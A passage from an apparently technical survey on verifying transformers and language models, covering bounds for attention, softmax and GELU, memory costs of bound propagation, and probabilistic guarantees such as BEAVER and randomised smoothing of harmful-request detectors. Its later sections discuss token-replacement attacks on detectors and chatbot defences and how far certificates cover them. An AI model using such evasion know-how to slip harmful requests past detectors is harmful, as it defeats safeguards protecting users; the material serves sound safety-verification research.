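A language model could instead write a new splitting rule as code, much as o1-preview wrote code for GANRA. The solver would then run the rule at full speed. If the rule took an hour to write and saved 2.7 seconds per query, as the new method did on the Deep network, it would save more time than it took to write after about 1,300 queries. The regular track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries. Testing the rule would take more time, and the tests would need to cover several kinds of network, since a rule that helps on one can slow the solver down on another.

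## Transformers as the network to be verified

Most of the networks in earlier sections consist of linear steps and ReLUs, which a solver can express exactly. Language models are transformers, whose layers also multiply computed values by each other, take exponentials and divide. Linear constraints and case splits cannot express these operations exactly, so a verifier has to bound them from above and below or use nonlinear arithmetic.

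A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token and updates them in twelve successive layers. Each layer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The model then computes a score for each of the 50,257 tokens that could come next.

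### Products in attention

For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The score for a pair of tokens comes from multiplying one token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each token's result is a weighted average of the values. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the whole step as

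softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is a constant that keeps the scores from growing too large.

The queries, keys and values are easy to encode because the network computes them by multiplying its input by fixed weights. An attention score, however, multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. If a query entry is q = x and a key entry is k = -x, their product is -x². This function is curved on every interval, so splitting the range of x into cases never makes it linear.

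A Reluplex-style solver therefore has to enclose each product. The usual method places it between two planes. If q lies between q₁ and q₂, and k lies between k₁ and k₂, the upper plane is

k₂q + q₁k - q₁k₂

When both numbers range from -1 to 1, this becomes q - k + 1. At q = 1 and k = 1 it equals the true product, 1, but at q = 1 and k = -1 it gives 3, while the true product is -1.

The largest error is the width of q's range times the width of k's range, which is 2 × 2 = 4 here. If both ranges were ten times narrower, the error would be at most 0.04. Products are much easier to enclose tightly in a tiny region than in a wide one.

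An SMT solver for polynomials, such as Z3 or GANRA, can express the products exactly. But Z3 solved only one of the 120 biology problems in GANRA's tests, and a transformer computes hundreds of thousands of products even for a short text.

### Exponentials and division in softmax

For n scores s₁ to sₙ, Bollig defines the softmax weight of score i as

e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + ... + e^sₙ)

A solver can turn the division into a product by requiring that the weight times the denominator equals the numerator. The exponentials are harder. No polynomial equals e^s over a whole interval, so an exact encoding needs a theory that includes the exponential function. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that researchers have not yet settled exactly how hard it is to verify networks with such functions.

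Bounding each operation separately can allow impossible values. Suppose two scores, s₁ and s₂, each lie between -1 and 1. The numerator of the first softmax weight then lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and the denominator between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing these ranges allows a weight of up to 3.69, although no softmax weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the weight as 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ - s₁)) gives the correct range, 0.12 to 0.88.

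Even correct ranges lose the information that the weights add up to 1. If both values are 10, their weighted average must be 10. A verifier that treats the two weights as independent can conclude only that the result lies between about 2.4 and 17.6.

The softmax that classifiers often apply at the end to turn scores into probabilities does not cause this problem. A verifier can leave it out because it does not change which score is highest. A designer could replace the softmax in attention with sparsemax, a similar but piecewise-linear function that case splits can express exactly, but the verifier would still have to handle the products of queries and keys, and of weights and values.

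### Normalisation and smooth activations

Transformers usually normalise each token's numbers before or after the attention and feed-forward layers. Layer normalisation subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so the results have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The extreme case of two numbers shows why layer normalisation is hard to bound. The larger number becomes 1 and the smaller becomes -1, so a tiny change from (5.01, 5) to (5, 5.01) reverses both results. Such jumps are unlikely in real networks, which add a small constant to the denominator and normalise hundreds of numbers at once. A verifier still has to rule out a denominator close to zero, which it can do only if its bounds on the earlier steps are tight.

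Batch normalisation is easier to encode. Its mean and standard deviation stay fixed after training, so it only multiplies each input by a constant and adds another, which a solver can express exactly.

GPT-2's feed-forward layers use the activation function GELU, which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. On the interval from -1 to 1, the linear upper bound for ReLU(x) is 0.5x + 0.5. This is 0.5 too high at x = 0, and splitting the interval there removes the error completely. For GELU(x), the linear upper bound is 0.5x + 0.34, and its largest error is 0.34. Splitting at 0 reduces the error to about 0.08 on each side, and further splits reduce it more, but never to zero.

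A verifier can still prove a property of such a network if the property holds with some margin, because enough splits will make the errors smaller than that margin. If the margin is very small, the number of splits can become enormous.

### Texts as inputs

The regions in earlier sections contain infinitely many inputs. Texts of a fixed length are finite in number but far too many to list, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may need as many runs as there are inputs. It recommends checking sets of texts that have a compact description, such as a simple pattern, instead of all texts up to some length.

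When the set of allowed texts is small, running the model on every text is a complete proof without a solver. If each of ten words has five allowed synonyms or spellings, there are about 9.8 million sentences. Checking them all at 1,000 runs per second would take less than three hours.

A solver can also encode the choice of token exactly. If three words are possible at one position, the encoding uses three variables, each 0 or 1, that sum to 1. The token's embedding is then the sum of the three words' embeddings, each multiplied by its variable. The Boolean part of an SMT solver can make these choices, much as it chooses the states of ReLUs.

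Most researchers instead allow the vector of numbers that represents a word to change slightly, as they would for pixels. Liu and colleagues select some words in a sentence and let each one's vector move up to a distance ε from the original. A proof then covers every synonym whose vector lies within this distance. It also covers countless vectors that match no word, just as the boxes used by Casadio and colleagues contain vectors that match no sentence.

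The operations compare as follows:

| Part of the network | With linear constraints and case splits | Exact alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by fixed weights, addition | Exact | Not needed |
| ReLU | Exact | Not needed |
| Batch normalisation | Exact | Not needed |
| Choice of token | Exact | Not needed |
| Query times key, weight times value | Approximate | Polynomial arithmetic |
| Layer normalisation | Approximate | Polynomial arithmetic |
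| Softmax in attention | Approximate | Arithmetic with exponentials |
| GELU as used in GPT-2 | Approximate | Arithmetic with exponentials |

### The count for GPT-2 small

Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, which run in parallel with different weights. Each query and key in a head has 64 entries. Attention is causal, meaning each token can use only itself and the tokens before it, so ten tokens form 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 query-key pairs per head. The feed-forward part of each layer has 3,072 hidden units and runs once per token.

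| Operation | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth activations | 12 layers × 3,072 units × 10 tokens | 368,640 |
| Exponentials | 12 layers × 12 heads × 55 pairs | 7,920 |
| Products of queries and keys | 7,920 pairs × 64 entries | 506,880 |
| Products of weights and values | 7,920 pairs × 64 entries | 506,880 |
| Layer normalisations | 25 per token × 10 tokens | 250 |

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. On a ten-token text, roughly one short sentence, GPT-2 small has over 1,200 times as many activations, as well as about a million products of two variables.

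Longer texts make the difference much larger, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. With 1,000 tokens, the model computes 37 million activations, 72 million exponentials and, for the scores alone, 4.6 billion products.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The difficulty of verifying a network comes mainly from the nonlinear operations whose inputs can vary enough to matter, and the number of such operations depends on the input region. Each parameter is a constant in the solver's formula, and multiplying by a constant is linear. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, fewer than the 138 million of VGGNet-16, the image classifier for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the 2026 competition.

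Suppose a property lets only the last of ten tokens change. Because attention is causal, the activations for the first nine tokens are constants, which leaves 36,864 activations that vary, a tenth of the total. The last token's query varies, but nine of the ten keys it is multiplied by are constants, so those products are linear. Only the product of the last token's query with its own key still has two varying factors. The number of products with two varying factors therefore falls from 506,880 to 9,216, a factor of 55.

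If the first token can change instead, every later token can attend to it, so the results of almost all the operations can vary. The formula for this query is much larger, even though both queries concern the same network and the same number of changed tokens.

The width of the region matters too, since a GELU is almost straight over a very narrow range.

The number of inputs that can change determines how well a verifier can split the input region. Halving every side of a box with five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, which is easy to handle, but doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs would give 2^3,072 boxes, which is too many to check.

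The competition benchmark cGAN has eight networks with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Each network generates a picture of a road with a vehicle ahead and then estimates the distance to that vehicle. Some of the networks contain vision transformers, which are transformers for images. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 queries, proving 8 properties and finding 12 violations. Both tools did much worse on a benchmark of vision transformers that are far smaller but have 3,072 inputs.

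### Vision transformers in the 2026 competition

That benchmark, called ViT, has two networks, each with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, that classify images of 32 × 32 pixels. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. The first network has two layers and uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so it has 4 patches per image. The second has three layers and uses patches of 8 × 8 pixels, so it has 16 patches per image. Both have three attention heads per layer. Each patch can attend to every patch, including itself, so the attention layers compute at least 96 exponentials in the first network and at least 2,304 in the second.

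The α,β-CROWN team, which built the benchmark, made the networks shallow and narrow on purpose and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The networks label about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly.

Each of the 200 properties requires the label to stay the same when every input number changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step between two shades in an ordinary image file. The limit was 100 seconds per query:

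| Tool | Properties proved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| N2v | 20 |

ACT's result on ViT is doubtful because ACT may have declared seven false properties proved on another benchmark. Other tools found eight violations there, while ACT found one and received seven penalties. On ViT, no tool found a violation that could expose such an error. The unconfirmed result lowered the other tools' scores, because the best tool on a benchmark sets the scale, but it did not change the overall ranking. α,β-CROWN lost 56 points in the whole regular track, 38.5 of them on ViT.

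Leaving ACT aside, the best result is α,β-CROWN's 61.5%. This figure applies to a filtered set of images, not to ordinary ones. The benchmark leaves out images that a basic form of bound propagation could easily verify, which makes it harder, and images on which a strong gradient attack succeeded, which removes most of the false properties.

A solver can fail on a transformer because the calculation does not fit in memory, the approximate bounds are too loose, or the search runs out of time before settling every case.

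### When the calculation does not fit in memory

The weights of GPT-2 small take up about 0.5 GB. Bound propagation needs much more memory, because α,β-CROWN and similar tools express the limits on one layer as linear functions of an earlier layer. On ten tokens, the feed-forward part of each GPT-2 layer has 30,720 activations. A table of coefficients linking two such layers would have 944 million entries and take up 3.8 GB. With 100 tokens, it would take up 377 GB. A verifier can calculate the table in pieces, but this takes longer.

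Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways to split α,β-CROWN's calculations across two graphics processors with 48 GB of memory each. One, tensor parallelism, stores half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficients on each processor and splits the calculation between them. On a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs, where each input could change by up to 0.01, this reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB on one processor to 13.5 GB on each of the two.

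To avoid constant communication between the processors, the tool calculated some intermediate limits with separate ranges for each neuron. This made the limits looser in deeper networks. The final limits were off by up to 5.6 on a network labelled 256×4 and by up to 792 on one labelled 256×6. They were still sound, but limits this loose would rarely prove anything.

The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. The processors assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before computing that layer and delete it afterwards. This method produced the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide, fully connected networks. It also allowed α,β-CROWN to complete a proof for one of the competition's CIFAR-100 image classifiers.

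The researchers found that the adjustable slopes of the lower lines use the most memory during branch and bound, and neither method addresses this. With one slope per activation, GPT-2 on ten tokens would need about 1.5 MB for each part of the search, so processing 10,000 parts at once would take 15 GB for the slopes alone. The researchers did not test any transformers, where the products in attention would also need memory.

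### When the limits are too loose

Loose limits lead to false alarms. Liu and colleagues try to reduce these by improving the planes that enclose each product.

When q and k range from -1 to 1, the planes q - k + 1 (from the earlier example) and -q + k + 1 are both valid upper limits on the product. The smaller of the two is also valid and much closer to the product, but it has a fold where the planes meet. If a verifier kept both planes for every product, the number of combinations would double with each product.

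The researchers' solution, BuFFeT, writes the fold as a ReLU. For any two numbers A and B, the smaller one is

A - ReLU(A - B)

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(A - B), where α is again between 0 and 1, gives the upper limit

(1 - α)A + αB

which is a mixture of the two planes and has no fold. The older method always uses α = 0.

The best choice of α depends on what the network does with the product. Suppose again that q = x and k = -x, with x between -1 and 1. These are the upper limits that the planes give for two possible outputs:

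| Output | True maximum | First plane (α = 0) | Second plane (α = 1) | Equal mixture (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qk | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| qk - 2x | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

For the first output, the equal mixture is best. For the second, the first plane gives the exact maximum and the others are worse.

One version of BuFFeT chooses between the planes with a simple rule based on the range of the ReLU's input. The other adjusts α step by step, much as α,β-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs, and stops as soon as the bounds prove the property.

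Liu and colleagues tested both versions on 10 models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a small version of the language model BERT. They ran 140 tasks on each model. BuFFeT, particularly the version that adjusts α, gave tighter results than the older method on most of the 1,400 tasks, but it took longer. None of the models generates text as GPT-2 does.

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses adjustable mixtures of earlier bounds. The method proved robustness in many cases where existing methods failed, and its advantage grew with network depth. Clark Barrett, one of the researchers, also worked on Reluplex, which relied on exact case splits. This line of work has since moved towards better approximations.

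Other verifiers use zonotopes, which express many numbers in terms of shared unknowns. *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, a 2025 framework for fairness certificates, defines a zonotope as the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + ... + βₘgₘ

where c is a central point, each g is a fixed list of numbers, and each β can be anything from -1 to 1. The framework draws a zonotope around the numbers that represent a word, carries it through the transformer and checks that the final set contains no unsafe output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies language models in a similar way with CORA, one of the tools in the competition.

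A linear step only changes the fixed numbers. At a nonlinear step, the verifier uses a straight line and adds a new unknown for the error. For x between -1 and 1, it can enclose GELU(x) as

0.5x + 0.17 + 0.17β

with a little extra for rounding. If every activation added an unknown in this way, GPT-2 would accumulate 368,640 of them on ten tokens. A verifier can combine unknowns to save memory, but this loosens the limits again.

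Ordinary zonotopes handle softmax poorly, according to Winninger (2025). A more flexible kind of zonotope can represent curved or separate sets more closely, but existing versions rely on mixed-integer programming, which takes exponential time. Winninger developed a faster approximation but warns that it may be too loose for large language models without further work.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to all of GPT-2 small to test whether the predicted next token stays the same throughout a small region around an input. It uses the model's derivatives to estimate how the most important scores change, and sets a separate, rougher limit on the rest of the 50,257 scores. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples.

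These certificates are weaker than the competition's proofs. The method multiplies its estimate of the error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 27 of the 50 samples, but tests showed that some of these certificates were wrong. The researchers raised the factor to 2 and then found no errors in 150 tests on GPT-2 and 300 on a small version of BERT. This is good evidence that errors are rare, but a factor chosen to pass a set of tests could still be too small for another input. The region is also tiny. If the radius applies to the numbers that represent each token, which are typically around 0.1 in GPT-2, the region probably contains no text other than the original.

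*ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), from the developers of NeuralSAT, proposes a way to represent sets of values in large GPT models. Its full title describes the work as a step towards verifying those models.

### When the splits do not finish

Branch and bound can make up for loose bounds, and it must eventually finish on ReLU networks because they have a finite number of activation states to try. That guarantee does not extend to products, exponentials and GELUs, which do not have a finite number of states. α,β-CROWN can split the range of any of these operations, but it must still approximate the operation on each part, and splitting one operation's range may barely affect the others.

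On the ViT benchmark, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries unsolved after 100 seconds each. More time would probably settle some of them, but the published results do not show how many were close to a proof. It is therefore unclear whether the tool needed ten times as many splits or a billion times as many. Tighter bounds would reduce the number of splits in either case.

A faster computer would help only modestly if splitting is the obstacle. If each split doubles the number of parts, a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only ten more levels of splits, while a single layer of GPT-2 has 30,720 activations on a text of ten tokens.

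### Where a good proposer could help

If a property is false, one input that violates it is enough to show this without a verifier. Running GPT-2 on ten tokens takes a fraction of a second, and the result doesn't depend on how well a verifier can approximate softmax. The same is true of models far too large for any verifier. A language model that proposes inputs can therefore get around a verifier's lack of memory, loose bounds and unfinished case splits, but only when the property is false.

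As with the chatbot filter, a language model would propose text that a person could type. PGD usually ends at a point that does not match any token's embedding, and moving to the nearest real token may remove the violation.

A language model would be much less useful on the ViT benchmark, because the inputs are pixels and the benchmark's builders had already removed most of the false properties.

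If the property is true, a proposed input cannot reduce the memory a proof needs or tighten its bounds. It can only show how loose those bounds might be. If a verifier's upper bound on an output is 3 and the best proposed input reaches 0.2, either the bound is far too high or a much worse input exists, and the two numbers are not enough to tell which.

A proposer might still help by naming the two or three words in a prompt whose replacement is most likely to change the answer, so that the verifier could keep the other tokens fixed. Fewer operations would then vary, especially if the chosen words came late in the text, and the calculation might fit in memory. The proof would cover only changes to those words. The proposer could also save time by suggesting which operations to split first.

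## Guarantees for language models without encoding the whole network

A solver that encodes a transformer's arithmetic runs out of memory, precision or time on models much smaller than current language models. Some researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that need only the model's outputs or token probabilities. These guarantees work for models with billions of parameters, but they cover much less than a solver's proof about a whole region of inputs would.

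### Why testing cannot finish

As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out, a checker that can only run a model, with no other information about it, may have to test every prompt in a set to prove that all the answers are acceptable. Suppose it skips one prompt and declares the model safe. Another model could give the same answers to all the tested prompts but a bad answer to the skipped one. The checker would get the same results from both models, so it would declare the bad one safe too.

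A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^23, five-token prompts. Testing them all at a million prompts per second would take about 10 billion years. Random sampling does not help much, since a checker that tests half of the prompts will miss a single bad one half the time.

This argument limits proofs of safety only. A proposer could find the bad prompt on its first try.

### Bounding the responses to one prompt

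In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) fix a single prompt instead of searching over prompts, and ask how likely the model's response is to satisfy a rule. The rule can be any program that reads a finished response and always gives the same verdict on the same text.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The tool BEAVER uses these probabilities to build a tree of possible responses, always continuing from the most probable branch that it has not yet settled. If that branch is an unfinished response, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all the next tokens. If the response is complete, BEAVER checks it against the rule.

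In the researchers' toy example, a user asks for a command that lists the files in a folder. The rule forbids several commands, including rm, which deletes files. After eight runs of the model, the tree looks like this:

| Response | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | Allowed |
| ls | 0.18 | Allowed |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | Allowed |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Forbidden |
| All others | 0.33 | Not settled |

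The allowed responses have a total probability of 0.58 and the forbidden one has a probability of 0.09, so the model satisfies the rule with a probability between 0.58 and 0.91. Such bounds are valid whenever the search stops. Here it stopped because every unsettled branch had a probability of at most 0.08, the chosen tolerance.

The search can finish because a branch with probability 0.001 contributes at most 0.001 to the chance of a violation, however many responses it contains. At any given length, fewer than 1,000 branches can have a probability above 0.001, since their probabilities add up to at most 1. For responses of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs to reach a tolerance of 0.001. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploring the tree reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs.

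They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three rules. The prompts combined benchmark requests with instructions meant to provoke violations. The rules forbade email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails; code that matches known insecure patterns; and text that a classifier scores as toxic. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the chance of a violation is above 10%, and as safe if it proves that the chance is 10% or less. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and undecided prompts:

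| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

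Checking a prompt took about two minutes for both the code and toxicity rules. The researchers also tried plain sampling, adding the exact probability of each distinct response to the bounds. With the same maximum number of runs, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling for toxicity and 1.2 times as many for code. Sampling wastes runs because it often repeats responses.

A "safe" verdict is weak here because it allows one response in ten to break the rule. A stricter standard would leave many more prompts undecided. For Qwen3-4B and the code rule, the probability of the unsettled responses totaled 25% on average at a tolerance of 0.001. Lowering the tolerance to 0.0001 reduced this to 15%, but took over 6,000 runs per prompt instead of about 1,200. The responses were also short, with at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other rules, and the number of branches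 grows with length. The reliability of a toxicity verdict also depends on the classifier that defines toxicity.

The results don't establish anything with certainty about other prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their prompts at random from larger sets, so they can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the email prompts are risky for every model. This bounds how common risky prompts are in that set, but not how bad the worst one is.

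A language model could propose responses that are likely to break the rule. The target model can compute the exact probability of a proposed response in one run, and each new violation lowers the upper bound by its probability. In the toy example, proposing "rm -rf /home" at the start would have lowered the bound to 0.91. But an improbable violation barely lowers the bound, and BEAVER already finds the probable ones early. The researchers tried a search rule that favours branches close to earlier violations. It changed the number of risky prompts by at most two in each test and needed 1.3 to 1.7 times as many runs.

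In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search only for violating responses, so their method can prove a prompt risky but never safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B. The reimplementation identified 20 risky prompts, and BEAVER identified 47.

An outside language model would probably be more useful for proposing prompts, which BEAVER does not search for at all.

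### Model checking a few tokens ahead

Model checking explores the states a system can reach and tests them against a formal property. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to generated text. Each state is the text so far, and each possible next token leads to a new state with a known probability. To keep the number of states manageable, the method follows only the most likely tokens at each step and sends the rest to an end state. Storm, a standard model checker, then computes the probability of reaching a text with the property.

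One test for copied text gave the models the opening words of *Lolita*. Gemma-7B produced a continuation more than 90% similar to the original with a probability of 0.33, and Gemma-2B with a probability of 0.06. The continuations were five tokens long. At each step the tool kept up to five candidate tokens, stopping sooner if their total probability reached 90%. This gave about 1,800 states per model, and building them took around two minutes. With up to 15 tokens per step, a check of gendered words in Mistral-7B's output needed over 250,000 states and 13 hours.

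Gross and colleagues describe such results as exact, but they are exact only for the reduced process. If the kept tokens cover exactly 90% of the probability at every step, only 0.9^5, or 59%, remains after five tokens. The other 41% is in end states, where the tool does not analyze the text, so the true probability that Gemma-7B copies the novel could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.74. BEAVER avoids this problem by including all the dropped probability in its upper bound.

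Each result also applies to only one prompt. When the researchers replaced "player" in the prompt "The player won because" with synonyms, male words were much more probable with "athlete" and "champ" than with "contestant" and "jock".

A proposer could add something here by suggesting continuations that begin with a dropped token, since the tool never examines those.

### Random changes to the prompt

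Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for many prompts at once. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to detectors, which are language models instructed to flag harmful requests before a chatbot answers them. A smoothed detector averages its scores over many randomly altered copies of a request. One version masks each token with probability β, and another replaces it with a random token.

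The guarantee concerns requests in which someone has replaced up to d tokens. With masking, the chance that the masks hide all d changed positions is β^d. When they do, the altered request looks exactly like the original, so the detector gives it the same score. For all other copies, the proof assumes the worst, which is that the detector misses the altered request completely. If the average score of the original is p, the average score of the altered request is therefore at least

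p - (1 - β^d)

With β = 0.1 and a perfect score of p = 1, this lower bound is 0.1 after one change, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. It shrinks so fast that the guarantee is useful only if a tiny average score triggers the detector. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so one flagged copy in about 22,000 is enough to raise the alarm. They chose this value by testing harmless prompts, but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5, the average number of certified changes fell to zero.

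The researchers used 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark and a million random copies of each. These are the average numbers of token changes they could certify with β = 0.1:

| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These numbers are small partly because a few changes can make a harmful request harmless, and a detector should then stop flagging it. By the researchers' own annotation, an average of 2.12 changes could be made to a request before this might happen, so the best certificates are close to this limit. Longer requests leave more room for improvement. When the researchers repeated each request five times, their estimate of the limit rose to 14.6 changes, while the certificates for Llama-3-8B reached at most 6.84.

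In another setting, the detector left the first ten tokens unchanged and randomised everything after them, including some added padding. With β = 0.25, the average number of certified changes rose to 6.57 for masking and 6.41 for random replacement. By the formula above, masking could certify at most seven.

There are about 475 billion ways to replace two tokens in a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000. A million runs can cover them all because averaging forces similar prompts to get similar scores, whereas under the counting argument, any prompt could behave differently from its neighbours. Unlike a box of embedding vectors, the certified set contains only actual sequences of tokens.

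The certificate for each request holds with 99% confidence, because the average score is estimated from random copies. It covers replaced tokens but not inserted or deleted ones. It applies only to the detector, so it does not limit what the chatbot says if a harmful request gets through.

### Simpler stand-ins for a transformer

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, which existing algorithms can analyse. A weighted automaton stores a fixed number of values, and each token it reads changes them by a fixed linear rule. For example, two values are enough to count the letter "a" in a text. They start at 1 and 0. Each "a" adds the first value to the second, and other letters change nothing, so the second value ends up as the count.

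The proposal covers transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward part. It first rewrites attention as a running calculation that updates its totals with each token. The published formula divides by the sum of the attention weights twice, but the rest of the method uses only the transformer's outputs, so it does not depend on this formula. The method then runs the model on every text made of a beginning and an ending of up to θ tokens each, and arranges the outputs in a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending. If only r of the rows are linearly independent, an automaton with r values can reproduce the model exactly on texts of up to θ tokens. A smaller automaton is only approximate, but its error has a known limit.

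The table is far too large for a real vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 6 × 10^18 entries. The guarantee would cover only texts of up to two tokens. There are about 2.5 billion of those, so testing each one directly would take much less computation. The researchers acknowledge that the required computation grows exponentially and have not tried the method on a real transformer. They suggest that sampling part of the table might help.

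They also describe a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton's. The test requires only samples of text, so it could work on a model whose weights are secret. But for texts of up to five tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would require roughly 6 × 10^21 samples by their formula, ignoring constant factors.

An SMT solver can help if a short program stands in for the network. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Theoretical work suggests that it can express the kinds of pattern that transformers learn reliably. One C-RASP program recognises correctly nested brackets by counting the opening and closing ones and checking that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. The researchers translate such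 programs into a form that a model checker can verify with the solvers Z3 and CVC5. The checker can prove, for instance, that two programs accept the same texts, however long those texts are. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total on each of their benchmarks.

However, these proofs apply to the program, which Jiang and colleagues' method learns from example texts rather than extracting it from a trained transformer. A language model could propose programs too, and the solver could check their properties, but someone would still have to show that a given transformer behaves like the program. Tests can show this only for the texts they include.

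### Between the best attack and the best bound

The true worst case for a language model, as for a single network's output, lies between the score of the best attack found so far and the best proved upper bound. A proposer can only raise the attack score, and a prover can only lower the bound.

The gap between the failures that attacks find and those that certificates rule out can be wide, even after serious work on both. Chen and colleagues ran a strong attack against several chatbot defences. It succeeded almost every time against defences without randomness, so the attack alone is nearly enough to show how weak those are. Against randomised defences it failed on over 60% of requests, although it could add 20 tokens to each. Certificates for smoothed detectors cover far fewer changes than that. The researchers suspect that randomness mostly hinders the attack's search, and that many successful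 attacks exist that it missed.

Better proof methods can also bring only small gains. Deshmukh and colleagues proved robustness for 62% of handwritten-digit images with basic linear bounds, 65% with adjustable ones, and still 65% with more exact bounds and neuron splits.

Across all prompts to a language model, BEAVER is likely to improve only the lower bound on the worst prompt's chance of a violation. If a proposer finds a prompt for which BEAVER proves at least a 40% chance of a violation, the worst prompt has at least that chance too. BEAVER cannot provide an upper bound below 100% for the whole set, because it would have to check every prompt.
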